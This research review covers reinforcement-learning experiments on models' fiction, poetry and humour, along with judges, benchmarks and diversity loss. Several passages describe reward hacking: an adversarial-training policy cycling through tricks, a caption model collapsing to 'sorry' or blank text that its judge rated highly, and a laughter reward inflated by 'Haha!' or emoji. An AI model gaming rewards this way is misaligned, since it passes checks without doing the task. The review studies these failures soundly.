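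In a blind test, two annotators scored a total of 60 responses from the models being compared. With ties counted as half, the trained model outscored the original 67.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 55% to 80%). It outscored Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size, 51.2% of the time (41% to 61%). These two models look about equal, but a test this small could have missed a moderate lead for either. Not all the prompts asked for fiction, and one of the trained model's best-received pieces was the background section of a study on supermarket software. Annotators liked the model's voice and its commitment to the prompt, but complained of heavy, jargon-filled language and details that contradicted each other.

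The team trained the model on stories of up to 4,000 words and tested it on requests for up to 12,000. At 8,000 to 12,000 words, the untrained model's rubric score fell to −11.8, from 35.1 for stories of up to 4,000 words, while the trained model scored 44.1. However, the trained model wrote only 72% of the requested length on average, and the scores came from GPT-5.4 rather than human readers. Most of the improvement came from ordinary GRPO, which reached 37.7 at these lengths without any human stories in the groups. Across all lengths, adding human stories raised the score by only 2.4 points, from 49.7 to 52.1, and the team trained each version only once.

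*LongWriter-Zero*'s results depend heavily on the benchmark. The model has 32 billion parameters and was trained specifically to write at length. In Lei and colleagues' tests, it scored 82.9 on WritingBench, almost level with GPT-4o's 83.4. On Rajendhran and colleagues' rubric, it scored −27.1, well below the untrained 9-billion-parameter model's 18.5. They found that it ran far past the requested length and repeated itself.

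### Small models, model judges and weak opponents

The policies in these experiments had between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters, and the two runs with the most detailed records lasted 160 and 1,300 steps. Model judges supplied nearly all the rewards and most of the evaluations. Several teams used a different judge for evaluation, which catches tricks that work on only one judge but not preferences that language models share. *POLARIS* took some of its pairwise ratings from Gemini 3 Flash, which had also rewarded it in training. The team notes that Gemini ranked *POLARIS*'s stories above its own, so it wasn't favouring itself. But it may still have favoured *POLARIS* because that model had been trained for 160 steps on Gemini's rewards.

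The human evaluations are more trustworthy, and they consistently show that training against a judge improves fiction and other writing. But they mostly compare a trained model with its untrained version or with another small model. A model could win about 70% of comparisons with Qwen3-4B and still write stories that an editor would reject after one page.

*POLARIS* includes published human stories in its tests, which use model judges. GPT-5.4 gave the human stories an average score of 68.7, compared with 52.1 for the trained model's stories and 72.4 for its own. Among the longest stories, the human ones scored higher than GPT-5.4's, at 71.4 to 59.5. Model judges can overrate model prose, so neither result is strong evidence of what readers would choose.

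The laboratories with the strongest models rarely explain how they train them to write fiction, and Moonshot's account of Kimi K2 omits the comparison that would show whether its method worked. The published experiments show that training with an imperfect judge can improve a small model's writing, but they don't show how much the same methods would improve a model that already writes far better than those small models.

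## Training experiments that do without a judge of quality

When a judge supplies the reward, its taste limits what the model can learn. Some researchers instead base the reward on a question with a definite answer, such as how well the model anticipates what an author wrote, whether a partner can guess the right words from its clue, or whether it solves a mathematics problem. None of these measures the quality of a story, so each method works only if getting better at the substitute task also improves writing.

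### Predicting the author's next chapter

In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) use published novels as the target. The model they train, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, reads a sketch of the whole novel, a summary of the story so far, notes on the three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasons and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the same model measures how predictable the novelist's actual chapter is with and without the plan.

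The measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The plan's score is

improvement = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it).

If the plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5%. It applies to every token, so a chapter of 2,500 tokens becomes more than ten quadrillion times as likely. Gurung and Lapata set the reward at 0 for improvements below 0.05%, 0.5 for those up to 1%, 0.9 for those up to 2%, and 1 above that, so this plan would receive 0.9. GRPO then trains the policy on this reward, without anyone having to judge whether a plan or a chapter is good.

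The training set was small, about 1,000 chapters from 22 novels. The frozen copy then wrote chapters for four other novels, and people who work in creative writing judged 20 pairs of chapters for every two methods being compared. Chapters written from trained plans beat chapters written without a plan by 13 to 4, with three ties, but chapters from untrained plans also beat those without a plan, by 12 to 6. Trained plans beat untrained plans by 11 to 6, and this is the comparison that isolates the effect of training. If training had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

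People's preferences also give the reward some support. Over 60 comparisons, they had a correlation of 0.33 with its improvement score, which is weak but probably not due to chance. The method helped a model with 3 billion parameters less, and that model's trained plans beat no plan by only 9 to 8. In early trials, annotators always preferred the author's real chapter to the model's.

Training also made the model's reasoning copy more from the material it was given. The share of its three-word sequences taken directly from that material rose from about 39% to about 70%. Some quotation is part of the design, but repeating names and facts may make the real chapter easier to predict without improving the plan.

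### Why the formula matters for long texts

A simpler reward would be the probability of the whole reference text. This works for a short mathematical answer but not for a chapter. If each token has a probability of 0.3, a text of 2,500 tokens has a probability of about 1 in 10¹³⁰⁷, so the reward is close to zero for every plan. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore recommends using the logarithm of the probability when the reference is long.

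Rewarding a model with the logarithm of an answer's probability fixes the arithmetic problem but doesn't guarantee useful reasoning. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, 2026) tested such rewards on long answers that no program could check, including mathematical proofs. The trained models' reasoning became very short, and they did about as well as models fine-tuned directly on the answers. Forcing them to keep reasoning made the results worse.

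Their method trains the model to reason and to reproduce the reference answer at the same time, so it can raise its reward by imitating the answers without reasoning. Gurung and Lapata prevented this by freezing the copy of the model that writes the chapter, so that only a better plan can raise the reward. The drawback is that only the plans improve, because the frozen copy still writes the prose.

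### A critic that looks for the human text

An adversarial critic doesn't require a model to predict one particular text, only to write something that could pass for human work. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained a single model in two competing roles. As the policy, it reads a prompt, reasons and writes a poem. As the critic, it compares that poem with a human poem for the same prompt and either picks out the human one or declares a tie. For poetry, the rewards were:

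| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the human poem | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the model's poem | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Unlike ordinary story contests, this form of self-play has a rule for winning, because each poem's author is on record. A critic that can only guess earns 0.5 on average, so declaring a tie does not lower its expected score. As the poems become more convincing, the critic has to find subtler differences.

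The game has its own form of reward hacking, in which the policy learned to cycle through a fixed set of tricks, returning to old ones once the critic could no longer detect them. Cai and colleagues countered this by drawing half of the critic's exercises from a store of all the policy's earlier answers.

They trained on about 40,000 poems from the website of the Poetry Foundation, after GPT-5 had written a prompt to fit each one. On 256 poems kept out of training, GPT-5 then chose between the model's poem and the human poet's. The model's poem won this often:

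| Training method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the poems | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.9% |
| Likelihood reward | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| Adversarial critic | 7.8% | 17.2% | 25.0% |

The critic produced much better results than copying the same poems, and its advantage grew with model size. However, no people judged the poems, and GPT-5 may have recognised some of the well-known human ones. The range of model sizes was also narrow, and the rewards fluctuated during training on poetry instead of settling as they did on mathematics.

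The likelihood result is weaker evidence against that reward than it seems, because the comparison in effect tested only one version of it. Cai and colleagues tried two versions and reported the better one, but one of the two raised any reward below −1 to −1. Almost any complete poem would have hit that limit, so nearly every attempt would have earned the same score.

Cai and colleagues also tested the critic by having the 7-billion-parameter model produce several answers to each prompt and letting the critic choose the best in a knockout tournament. This raised accuracy in mathematics from 57.5% to 68.4%, but the win rate in poetry stayed at 25.0%. The critic could apparently tell a human poem from a model's but was not much good at picking the best of the model's own poems.

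### Likeness is not quality

Both methods treat human writing as the right answer, so they penalise some good writing. Suppose an author's heroine dies in a fire. A plan in which she escapes might lead to a better chapter, but it lowers the reward because it makes the real chapter harder to predict. A critic can also learn to reject a brilliant poem because no human in the collection writes that way.

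If adversarial training succeeded completely, the model's poems would be indistinguishable from those in the collection, and a fair judge would prefer them half the time. Cai and colleagues derive their method from making the human answers as likely as possible, so nothing in it trains the model to surpass them. SPIN, the form of self-play that converges to its training data, has the same limit.

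That limit depends on the texts, so choosing them still requires a judgment of quality. Gurung and Lapata picked novels partly for their popularity and critical acclaim. The models in these experiments lost to every real chapter and to three-quarters of the real poems, so a model that could write like the best of those novels would be far better than any of them. Training for likeness may eventually limit improvement, but it isn't what held these models back. Fine-tuning on one author's books has a similar aim, and researchers have tested it on much stronger models using blind readings.

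### Learning from a word game

Word games give models practice with language and have outcomes that a program can check. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead teammates to certain words on a board and away from the rest. The clue "platform" could link "chair", "altar" and "stage". In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on a simplified version of the game, hoping that finding such links would make the models more creative.

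The model practises both giving clues and guessing. When it gives a clue, a frozen copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash does the guessing, and the reward is

(share of target words guessed) − (share of non-target words guessed) − (share of guesses that aren't on the board).

Suppose a board has four target words and three others. If the guesser picks three targets and one wrong word, the reward is 3/4 − 1/3 − 0, or about 0.42. Gemini's guesses still affect the reward, so the policy could learn clues that work better for Gemini than for people. But Gemini only guesses words, and a program counts the correct ones, so Gemini doesn't have to judge whether a clue is creative.

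After 230 training steps, the model with 8 billion parameters had improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, mostly by small amounts. These are the results closest to fiction and humour:

| Test | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories of 1,000 words (0–100) | 31.4 → 31.7 | 39.3 → 39.6 | 48.2 → 48.8 |
| Creativity of five-sentence stories | 2.28 → 2.15 | 2.67 → 2.67 | 2.67 → 2.86 |
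| Matching captions to *New Yorker* cartoons | 40.6% → 43.3% | 53.6% → 53.9% | 57.1% → 59.6% |
| Explaining why a caption is funny | 2.09 → 2.19 | 2.49 → 2.55 | 2.78 → 2.85 |

Longer stories improved by less than one point out of 100, as scored by Claude Opus 4.7, which readers probably wouldn't notice. The gains on cartoons are a little larger, but those tests measure only whether a model understands a joke. Deshpande and colleagues didn't test whether it could rank captions by humour or write funnier ones.

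Some skills got worse. When asked for lists of unrelated words, the smallest model used only half as many different words as before, and the 4-billion-parameter model lost about a third of its variety. The largest model became slightly more varied but solved fewer *New York Times* Connections puzzles, because its longer reasoning led it to break the puzzle's rules more often. These puzzles also involve grouping words and are among the tests most like the training game.

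Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't isolate the effect of word association. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic, for example, might have produced the same small gains. *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025) rewarded associative thinking more directly and found larger gains. These were 8–13% across storytelling, coding and data visualisation, and were largest in storytelling. Neither study had readers compare stories from before and after training.

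Other researchers have trained language models by self-play on adversarial word games, board games and other contests. Deshpande and colleagues' review of this work finds that the models commonly get better at reasoning tasks unrelated to the game. None of the gains it describes are in fiction. The poetry experiment by Cai and colleagues is therefore the most direct evidence here that competition between copies of a model can improve creative writing, and it relied on human poems rather than discovering good poetry through play.

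### Transfer from mathematics and code

The closest controlled test of Dario Amodei's argument about transfer measures conversation rather than fiction. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same base model with the same algorithm and number of prompts, changing only the kind of prompt and the reward.

They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two sets of general requests on which a model judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. The 4-billion-parameter model won this often:

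| Reinforcement learning | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, with a rule checking answers | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| Conversation, then mathematics | 52.2% | 80.2% |
| Conversation, then checkable questions from many subjects | 60.4% | 78.7% |

Training on mathematics alone produced a large improvement, equal to 45% of the gain from conversation training on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% on Arena-Hard, so skills do carry over. But the training started from a base model, which had not been trained to respond to requests. Some of the gain may come from learning to give complete, relevant answers, which the leading models already do.

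The last two rows are more relevant to those models because they show the effect of further training on checkable tasks when a model can already hold a conversation. Training on mathematics lowered the model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 9 points and left its Arena-Hard score almost unchanged. Training on questions from many subjects made little difference to either score. Using more checkable questions from the start didn't help much either. General-Reasoner, which other researchers trained on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

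Transfer in the opposite direction was surprisingly strong. Training on conversation raised accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost as much as training on mathematics did (79.8%). Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may already give higher scores to correct, well-reasoned answers. Training with the rule that checks mathematical answers, by contrast, improved only some of the qualities that the reward model scores.

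Reasoning may still help with writing if the reward suits the task. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) trained models to reason before answering open-ended requests and used a reward model to score the answers. The reasoning models beat similar models that answered immediately by 1.5 to 4 points on average, and were usually better at creative writing. This supports the use of reasoning for writing, but it doesn't show that models can learn to reason this way from training on mathematics or code.

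There is even less evidence on how training on code affects writing. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks and found gains of 4.7 to 20 points on six outside benchmarks, including SWE-Marathon, which tests long software projects, and Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line. These gains are transfer between related technical tasks and don't show how the training affected the model's prose.

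None of these studies measured how training on mathematics or code alone changed readers' opinions of a model's fiction. Amodei could be right about much larger models trained on a wider range of tasks. The available experiments suggest that mathematics or code training substantially improves an untrained model's conversation, but has little benefit or does some harm when the model has already learned to converse.

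### What each method needs to scale

| Method | What it needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting real chapters | Good novels and summaries of them | It rewards the author's choices even when others would work better |
| Adversarial critic | A human text for every prompt | Training is unstable, and the target is likeness |
| Word games | Game boards and a reliable guesser | Winning uses few of the skills that fiction needs |
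| Mathematics and code | Problems with checkable answers | Benefits to open-ended work level off early |

Human texts are unlikely to run short soon. Gurung and Lapata got about 46 training examples from each novel, so 100,000 novels would supply more than four million. Computing power is a bigger constraint, because the model must reprocess the whole chapter to score each plan. Programs can generate boards and problems almost without limit, but much of that practice may be useless for fiction. The two methods that learn from human texts are more closely connected to good writing, and they produced the larger gains in these experiments. The largest models trained with these methods had only 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the same training would help a model that already imitates human writing well.

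## Experiments on humour

Jokes are easier to experiment on than chapters or poems. People can judge a joke in seconds, and caption contests and joke forums have collected their votes for years. Researchers can therefore study where a model goes wrong when its joke fails. The model may never have written a good joke, may have written one but put forward another, or may have picked one that suits a different audience.

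### Judging cartoon captions

*The New Yorker* runs a contest in which readers write captions for a cartoon. The editors choose three finalists, and the public rates entries online. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović et al., 2022) turned the contest into a test for language models. In one task, a model reads two captions for the same cartoon and predicts which one people will prefer. Early models got about 70% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

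Fine-tuning on votes closed much of the gap. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), Zhou, Chen and colleagues gave a model better descriptions of the cartoons and explanations of the jokes, then trained it on the crowd's preferences. The model reached 82.4% accuracy, about level with five human experts, one of them Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor. Prompting it to judge as a particular kind of person had little effect. The experts' score isn't an upper limit, because knowing cartoons is a different skill from predicting a crowd's preferences.

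Editors and crowds also disagree, and Spangher and colleagues used that disagreement to build a harder ranking test. For each contest, they compared the three finalists with the crowd's 20 favourites among the captions the editors had passed over, along with 60 other entries. As a check, they included captions of known quality. A first-placed finalist scored 0.667, a random entry that the crowd disliked scored 0.378, and a scrambled, meaningless caption scored 0.121. It is therefore much harder to tell which of two good captions an editor will choose than to tell good captions from bad.

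Mankoff also worked on the latest attempt, *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026), with a team from Koç University and Hacettepe University in Turkey. The training was based on the theory that a joke presents something incongruous and then resolves it by making sense of it in an unexpected way. A model with 72 billion parameters beat other models at judging jokes, according to Antipov (2026), in *Смешной мем или кринж — ИИ знает лучше вас*. That headline, which means "Funny meme or cringe: AI knows better than you", overstates this result. The Daily Cartoonist's *Can AI Be Taught Gag Writing?* (2026) raised a different question, since the paper is about understanding humour rather than writing it.

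### A caption judge as a reward

A judge that does fairly well on pairs of human captions may still be useless for training. Lange (2026) tested this with live reinforcement learning in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology. Lange trained a judge on the caption contest's ratings, and it picked the better-rated caption in 65% of pairs from cartoons it hadn't seen.

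One of the judge's mistakes involved a cartoon of hunters camped on a mammoth's back. People preferred the caption "Pachydermatologists", which works only for a reader who pictures the hunters as skin parasites, but the judge preferred "I prefer it to the spray." The judge had also learned to mark down captions containing the @ sign, which usually came from a contestant's name left in the data. Deleting the sign and the name raised the score of 70.5% of these captions.

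The caption writer was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that worked from a written description of each cartoon. Lange first fine-tuned it on highly rated human captions, then trained it using GRPO, with rewards based on the judge's score and on a second measure that balances how surprising a caption is against how relevant it is to the cartoon.

With small training steps, the model barely changed, and more than 70% of its captions were word for word the same as before. With larger steps, the judge's average score rose from 0.85 to 1.09, but the model now gave the same caption to all 44 cartoons in the validation set. Depending on the run, that caption might be the word "sorry", the word "myth" over and over, or blank space. The judge scored such captions above the varied, natural ones the model had written before.

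Lange looked for other explanations. A trivial reward for captions above a minimum length did change the model's behaviour, so the training code worked. Neither sampling 32 captions per cartoon instead of eight nor removing the KL penalty made a difference. Two other training algorithms also failed to make the captions funnier. The reward is therefore the most likely cause, although a stronger judge might have given different results.

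Lange also asked 46 people to rank three captions for each of 20 cartoons, which gave 920 rankings:

| Source of caption | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Human contestant | 66.4% | 12.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 18.9% | 41.9% |
| The same model after GRPO | 14.7% | 45.4% |

In the full rankings, people placed the human caption above the GRPO model's 79% of the time, whereas the judge had favoured the GRPO model over human captions in 60% of its comparisons. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because people saw only human captions from the top tenth of entries, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Between the two model captions, people split 52 to 48 in favour of the one without reinforcement learning. An even split would be expected, since GRPO had barely changed the model.

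### Predicted laughter

Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, tried to reward humour in ordinary conversation, where there are no contest votes to learn from. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, works through an office task, such as sorting a supply closet, with another language model that sometimes teases, jokes or complains. The policy's prompt asks for natural replies and doesn't mention being funny.

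A third model, GLM-4.5-Air, acts as the audience. After each of the policy's replies, it continues the conversation as the other participant, and the reward depends on how likely its next response is to begin with laughter. If L is the natural logarithm of that probability, the humour score for the reply is

(L + 18.4) / 18.4,

with a minimum of zero. A score of 1 means that laughter is certain, and 0 means that its probability is about one in 100 million or less.

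This reward is easy to cheat. Larson added "Haha!" to the end of replies in 500 conversations, which raised L by an average of 6.36, making laughter about 580 (e^6.36) times as likely. A laughing emoji made it about 310 times as likely, and a cheerful "Nice!" about three times. Laughter is contagious among people too, but a policy trained on this reward could learn to laugh at its own remarks without becoming funnier.

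Removing laughter only from the policy's lines still let the partner's laughter inflate the humour score. If the partner had laughed earlier, the audience model predicted more laughter whatever the policy wrote, which raised the score by about 0.10 on turns that followed a partner's laugh. Larson therefore removed laughter from both speakers' lines before the audience model read them. Eight of the strongest cues that Larson had planted to test the reward then gained almost nothing, but three emoji and "xD", which the filter didn't recognise, still made predicted laughter between 80 and 270 times as likely. The trained policy hardly ever used these four cues, so the results show weaknesses in the reward rather than exploits the policy had learned.

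Larson also tried to measure surprise directly. One model predicted an ordinary reply and then a reply with a twist. To pass, the policy's reply had to differ in meaning from the ordinary prediction and be closer to the twist. The test passed 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words Larson had shuffled into nonsense. Adding a fluency check filtered out the shuffled replies, but the combined test also rejected some witty ones and failed further validation, so Larson abandoned it.

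### What improved in Larson's runs

Larson trained the policy in three successive runs of 200 GRPO steps, using the repaired audience score only in the last. The final evaluation combined humour with good behaviour:

C = F × (1 − S) × (1 + T/2) × B.

F is the share of replies that stay on topic, S measures how much the policy repeats itself, and T is the average humour score. B is 0 if any reply contains Chinese characters or text between asterisks, and 1 otherwise. Over 1,000 matched conversations, C rose by 0.0903, from 0.652 to 0.742. T rose by 0.0092, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance.

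Little of the improvement came from humour. T has a weight of one half and the other factors can't exceed 1, so a rise of 0.0092 in T adds only about 0.005 to C. Most of the rest came from avoiding failures, as the policy mainly learned to stay on topic and keep to the format. The number of conversations scoring zero fell from 184 to 110. Successful conversations scored about 0.83 on average, so this alone adds about 0.06 to C.

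A rise of 0.0092 in T makes the predicted laughter about 18% more likely, a tiny effect compared with that of typing "Haha!". Two repeat evaluations gave gains of 0.0148 and 0.0086, again below the target. An earlier run had put 60% of the reward's weight on laughter and raised T by only 0.003, so the weighting wasn't the main obstacle.

The scale of L may be part of the problem. In the first run, L averaged about −14.3, which corresponds to the audience model giving laughter a probability below one in a million. Small changes in a probability that low may depend more on phrasing than on amusement. Larson had no human ratings of the trained policy's conversations, so it is unknown whether people would find the policy any funnier. Larson doesn't conclude that reinforcement learning can't teach conversational humour, and testing one kind of reward on one model couldn't establish that.

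### Choosing better examples

*HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) focuses on the jokes used to train a model with 7 billion parameters. Ajayi and Mitra wrote instructions for six comic personas, including a cynic, an absurdist and a lover of puns, each based on a psychological theory of humour. Two larger models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B, wrote four jokes in each persona for each of 1,200 prompts, or 28,800 jokes in all. Llama 3.3 70B then compared the 24 jokes for each prompt in pairs, and the ten best became training examples.

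With Llama as the judge on 400 new prompts, the fine-tuned model came third of 15 with a rating of 1,128, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,059. Ajayi and Mitra then tried to improve the model with two methods that learn from preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse jokes without a separate reward model, scored 1,124, statistically tied with the fine-tuned model. Their variant of GRPO scored 1,071.

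That second result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning as other teams use it, because the model wrote no new jokes during training. The method ranked the same 24 stored jokes once and gave the better ones more weight in fine-tuning, so the model had no chance to discover jokes its teachers hadn't written. In Lange's experiment, the model did write new jokes during training, but the experiment failed for a different reason.

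Training the model to reason before joking usually lowered its rating too. Ajayi and Mitra call this the "explainer trap", because the model tends to explain its joke instead of telling it. But one reasoning version beat its counterpart under a second judge. In another experiment, further training on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli lowered the rating from 1,084 to 653, which implies that the model would lose about 92% of contests with its earlier version. Ajayi and Mitra suggest that stand-up depends on delivery. Model judges may also prefer jokes that resemble a model's.

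The human check was too small to rule that out. Three volunteers compared 60 pairs of jokes and were unanimous on only 31.7%. Llama matched their consensus on 35 pairs (58.3%). If every verdict was a choice between two jokes, random guessing would match at least 35 pairs about one time in eight. Allowing ties would lower the score expected from guessing, but even then 60 pairs give weak support to a ranking built on 42,000 model verdicts.

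### Model judges that agree with each other

*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) developed this kind of judging into a public leaderboard. The judge compares two jokes on the same prompt and must name the comic devices in the winner and the faults in the loser, using fixed lists drawn from a linguistic theory of humour. When asked for absolute scores, judges had given nearly everything the same mark. Some judges also favoured jokes from their own model family. Ajayi and Mitra concluded that no model judges humour reliably by default.

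With the structured instructions, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B ranked nine models almost identically. Their Kendall correlation was 0.889, which means they put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order.

This agreement shows that the ranking is repeatable, but not that people would rank the models the same way. HumorGen's good result on this leaderboard calls for particular caution because each judge has a connection to the model. Llama chose the jokes that HumorGen learned from, and one of HumorGen's teachers was a Qwen model.

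### A contest decided by people

The largest test with human voters was a contest called MWAHAHA, short for "Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate". It was part of SemEval-2026, an annual series of competitions in language processing. Under the rules in MWAHAHA (2025), each joke had to either use two words that rarely occur together or respond to a given headline. The organisers set these constraints to stop systems from repeating old jokes, which language models are known to do. Entrants could write in English, Spanish or Chinese, and separate subtasks involved captioning short animated images.

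Voters, who included internet volunteers and paid annotators, saw two entries for the same prompt and chose the funnier one. The organisers converted the votes into Elo ratings. Systems share a rank when the votes show no statistically significant difference between them, according to MWAHAHA's *Results* page.

The organisers also entered a baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, and none of the 37 participating teams clearly beat it. In *SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) report that the baseline tied for first place in every subtask and that most of the elaborate systems surpassed it only by amounts within the margin of error. When one team asked about its ranking, Castro replied in *Clarification Regarding Competition Ranking* (2026) that the team shared first place with eight other systems, including the baseline.

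In a trial round in December 2025, one English entry seemed to do much better than the baseline. *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025) reports ratings of 1,282 for the entry and 1,096 for the baseline, which implies that the entry would win about 74% of contests between them. No system had a clear lead over the baseline in the final.

*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) describes the system that ranked first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. For each prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 together wrote 50 jokes by listing associations and combining them. A program removed jokes that broke the rules or nearly repeated one another. Another model then compared the remaining jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and a clear punchline. A simple statistical model, trained on human choices, used these comparisons to predict which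 joke people would prefer.

The system's English rating was 1,041, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,009 to 1,064. It would beat a system rated 1,000 about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage for a system that used a trained selector and 50 drafts from three leading models.

Luting Hou's entry used live GRPO with a joke-rating model as the reward. According to its description, the method reliably produces genuinely funny jokes. That may be true, but no entry in the contest was significantly funnier than a plainly prompted model, so the results give no sign that reinforcement learning added much.

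### Writing, selecting and knowing the audience

Tikhonov and Ivanov argue that modern models write plenty of plausible jokes and that the bottleneck is selecting the right one. They point out that comparisons with human humour are often unfair because the human jokes have already succeeded with an audience, while the model's joke is often its first attempt. Lange's study had this flaw, since each model caption competed against one from the top tenth of human entries. Larson cites a 2024 captioning study by Zhang and colleagues in which selecting the best of several captions won more often overall than training with RLHF.

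Selection can't help if none of the drafts is good. Lange read 1,400 captions that versions of the small Qwen model had written for two cartoons. Only 335, about 24%, made real use of the scene, and Lange found only a few funny in context. At that size, the model's writing ability still limits the results, even with a perfect judge.

The contest doesn't show whether, with stronger models, the 50 drafts contained no joke much better than the baseline's or the selector failed to find it. Adding a person didn't guarantee success. Utsav Arora's BAHAHA entry, which also produced up to 50 candidates, combined automatic ranking with human judgement and came second in Chinese and fifth in both captioning subtasks. A person who selects by personal taste can misjudge what voters will like, too.

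The strongest evidence that audiences matter comes from Tikhonov and Ivanov's tests of their selector. They trained it on one set of human preferences at a time and measured how often it correctly predicted the choices in each of the others. The sets came from votes on Reddit, assessors hired through Scale AI, and visitors to Humor Arena, a website where people compare jokes written by models.

| Trained on | Correct on Reddit | Correct on Scale AI | Correct on Humor Arena |
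|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

A selector trained on Reddit votes predicted those votes well but was close to chance on the other two datasets. Some of that failure may come from known flaws in Reddit votes rather than differences in taste. The jokes also differed between datasets, and Humor Arena contained only jokes written by models. Still, the Scale AI selector did better on both datasets it wasn't trained on than the Reddit selector did on its other two, so some preferences carry over.

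By the earlier formula for best-of-n selection, a selector that is right on 77% of pairs should pick a joke about 1.7 standard deviations above the average of 50 drafts. At 61%, the gain falls to about 0.8, and at 51% it almost disappears. The same pool of jokes could therefore seem to contain good jokes or not, depending on how well the selector matches the audience's taste. Tikhonov and Ivanov had hoped to use the trial round to adjust their selector to the contest's voters, but the procedure didn't allow it, so they relied on Humor Arena's visitors instead.

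The setting matters as well as the audience. Larson trained a separate scorer on *New Yorker* ratings, and it learned to rank captions for new cartoons. When applied to office conversations, its rankings ran opposite to the audience model's predictions of laughter. Either model could have been wrong, but a dry line that suits a cartoon may be a poor reply to a colleague with a broken spreadsheet. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria predict upvotes on one joke forum fairly well, but the results above suggest that this success may not extend far beyond that forum.

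Small models, then, first need to write better jokes, whereas the strongest models are more likely to need better selection among their drafts, which depends largely on knowing the audience. The conclusion about the strongest models is less certain because nobody has measured how good the best joke in a strong model's pool is. Researchers could test this by having one group of voters pick its favourite from all 50 drafts, then having a second group with similar tastes compare that favourite with the selector's choice and the baseline's joke. If the voters' favourite won easily, better selection would be worth the effort, but if it only drew level, the models would need to write better jokes.

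## Studies of sameness in model writing

Choosing the best of 50 drafts helps only if the drafts differ, and language models tend to write much the same thing each time. Ratings of single texts don't reveal this repetition. A thousand readers might each see a slightly different version of a story about a lonely lighthouse keeper and give it 8 out of 10, but a magazine that had already published one version would gain little from publishing the others.

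*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some writers received ideas from a model. Evaluators found these writers' stories more creative and better written than those of unaided writers, but the stories were also more alike. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reports that each additional model-written essay adds less variety to a collection than the one before, and that the decline is steeper than for human essays.

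### How a small preference becomes a habit

RLHF rewards each output separately, so the thousandth story about a lighthouse gets as much reward as the first. Only the KL penalty preserves variety. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the exact balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

Let p₀(y) be the probability of a story y under the starting model, p(y) its probability after training, R(y) its reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

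(average reward) − β × (KL divergence from the starting model).

At the best possible p, moving a little probability from one story to another can't raise this total. That is true only if

R(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y))

has the same value for every story, since otherwise the model could gain by writing more of the stories for which it is larger. Rearranging gives

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The trained model is the starting model with each story's probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward.

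Suppose that half of a model's stories end happily and half sadly, and that a reward model scores happy endings 0.1 higher on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means readers prefer the happy ending in 52.5% of pairs, so they are almost indifferent. With β = 1, the best policy also writes happy endings 52.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds of a happy ending rise to e to 1, or 73% of stories. With β = 0.02, they rise to e⁵ to 1, or 99.3% of stories. The average reward rises by less than 0.05, so the loss of nearly every sad ending would be hard to detect from ratings of single stories.

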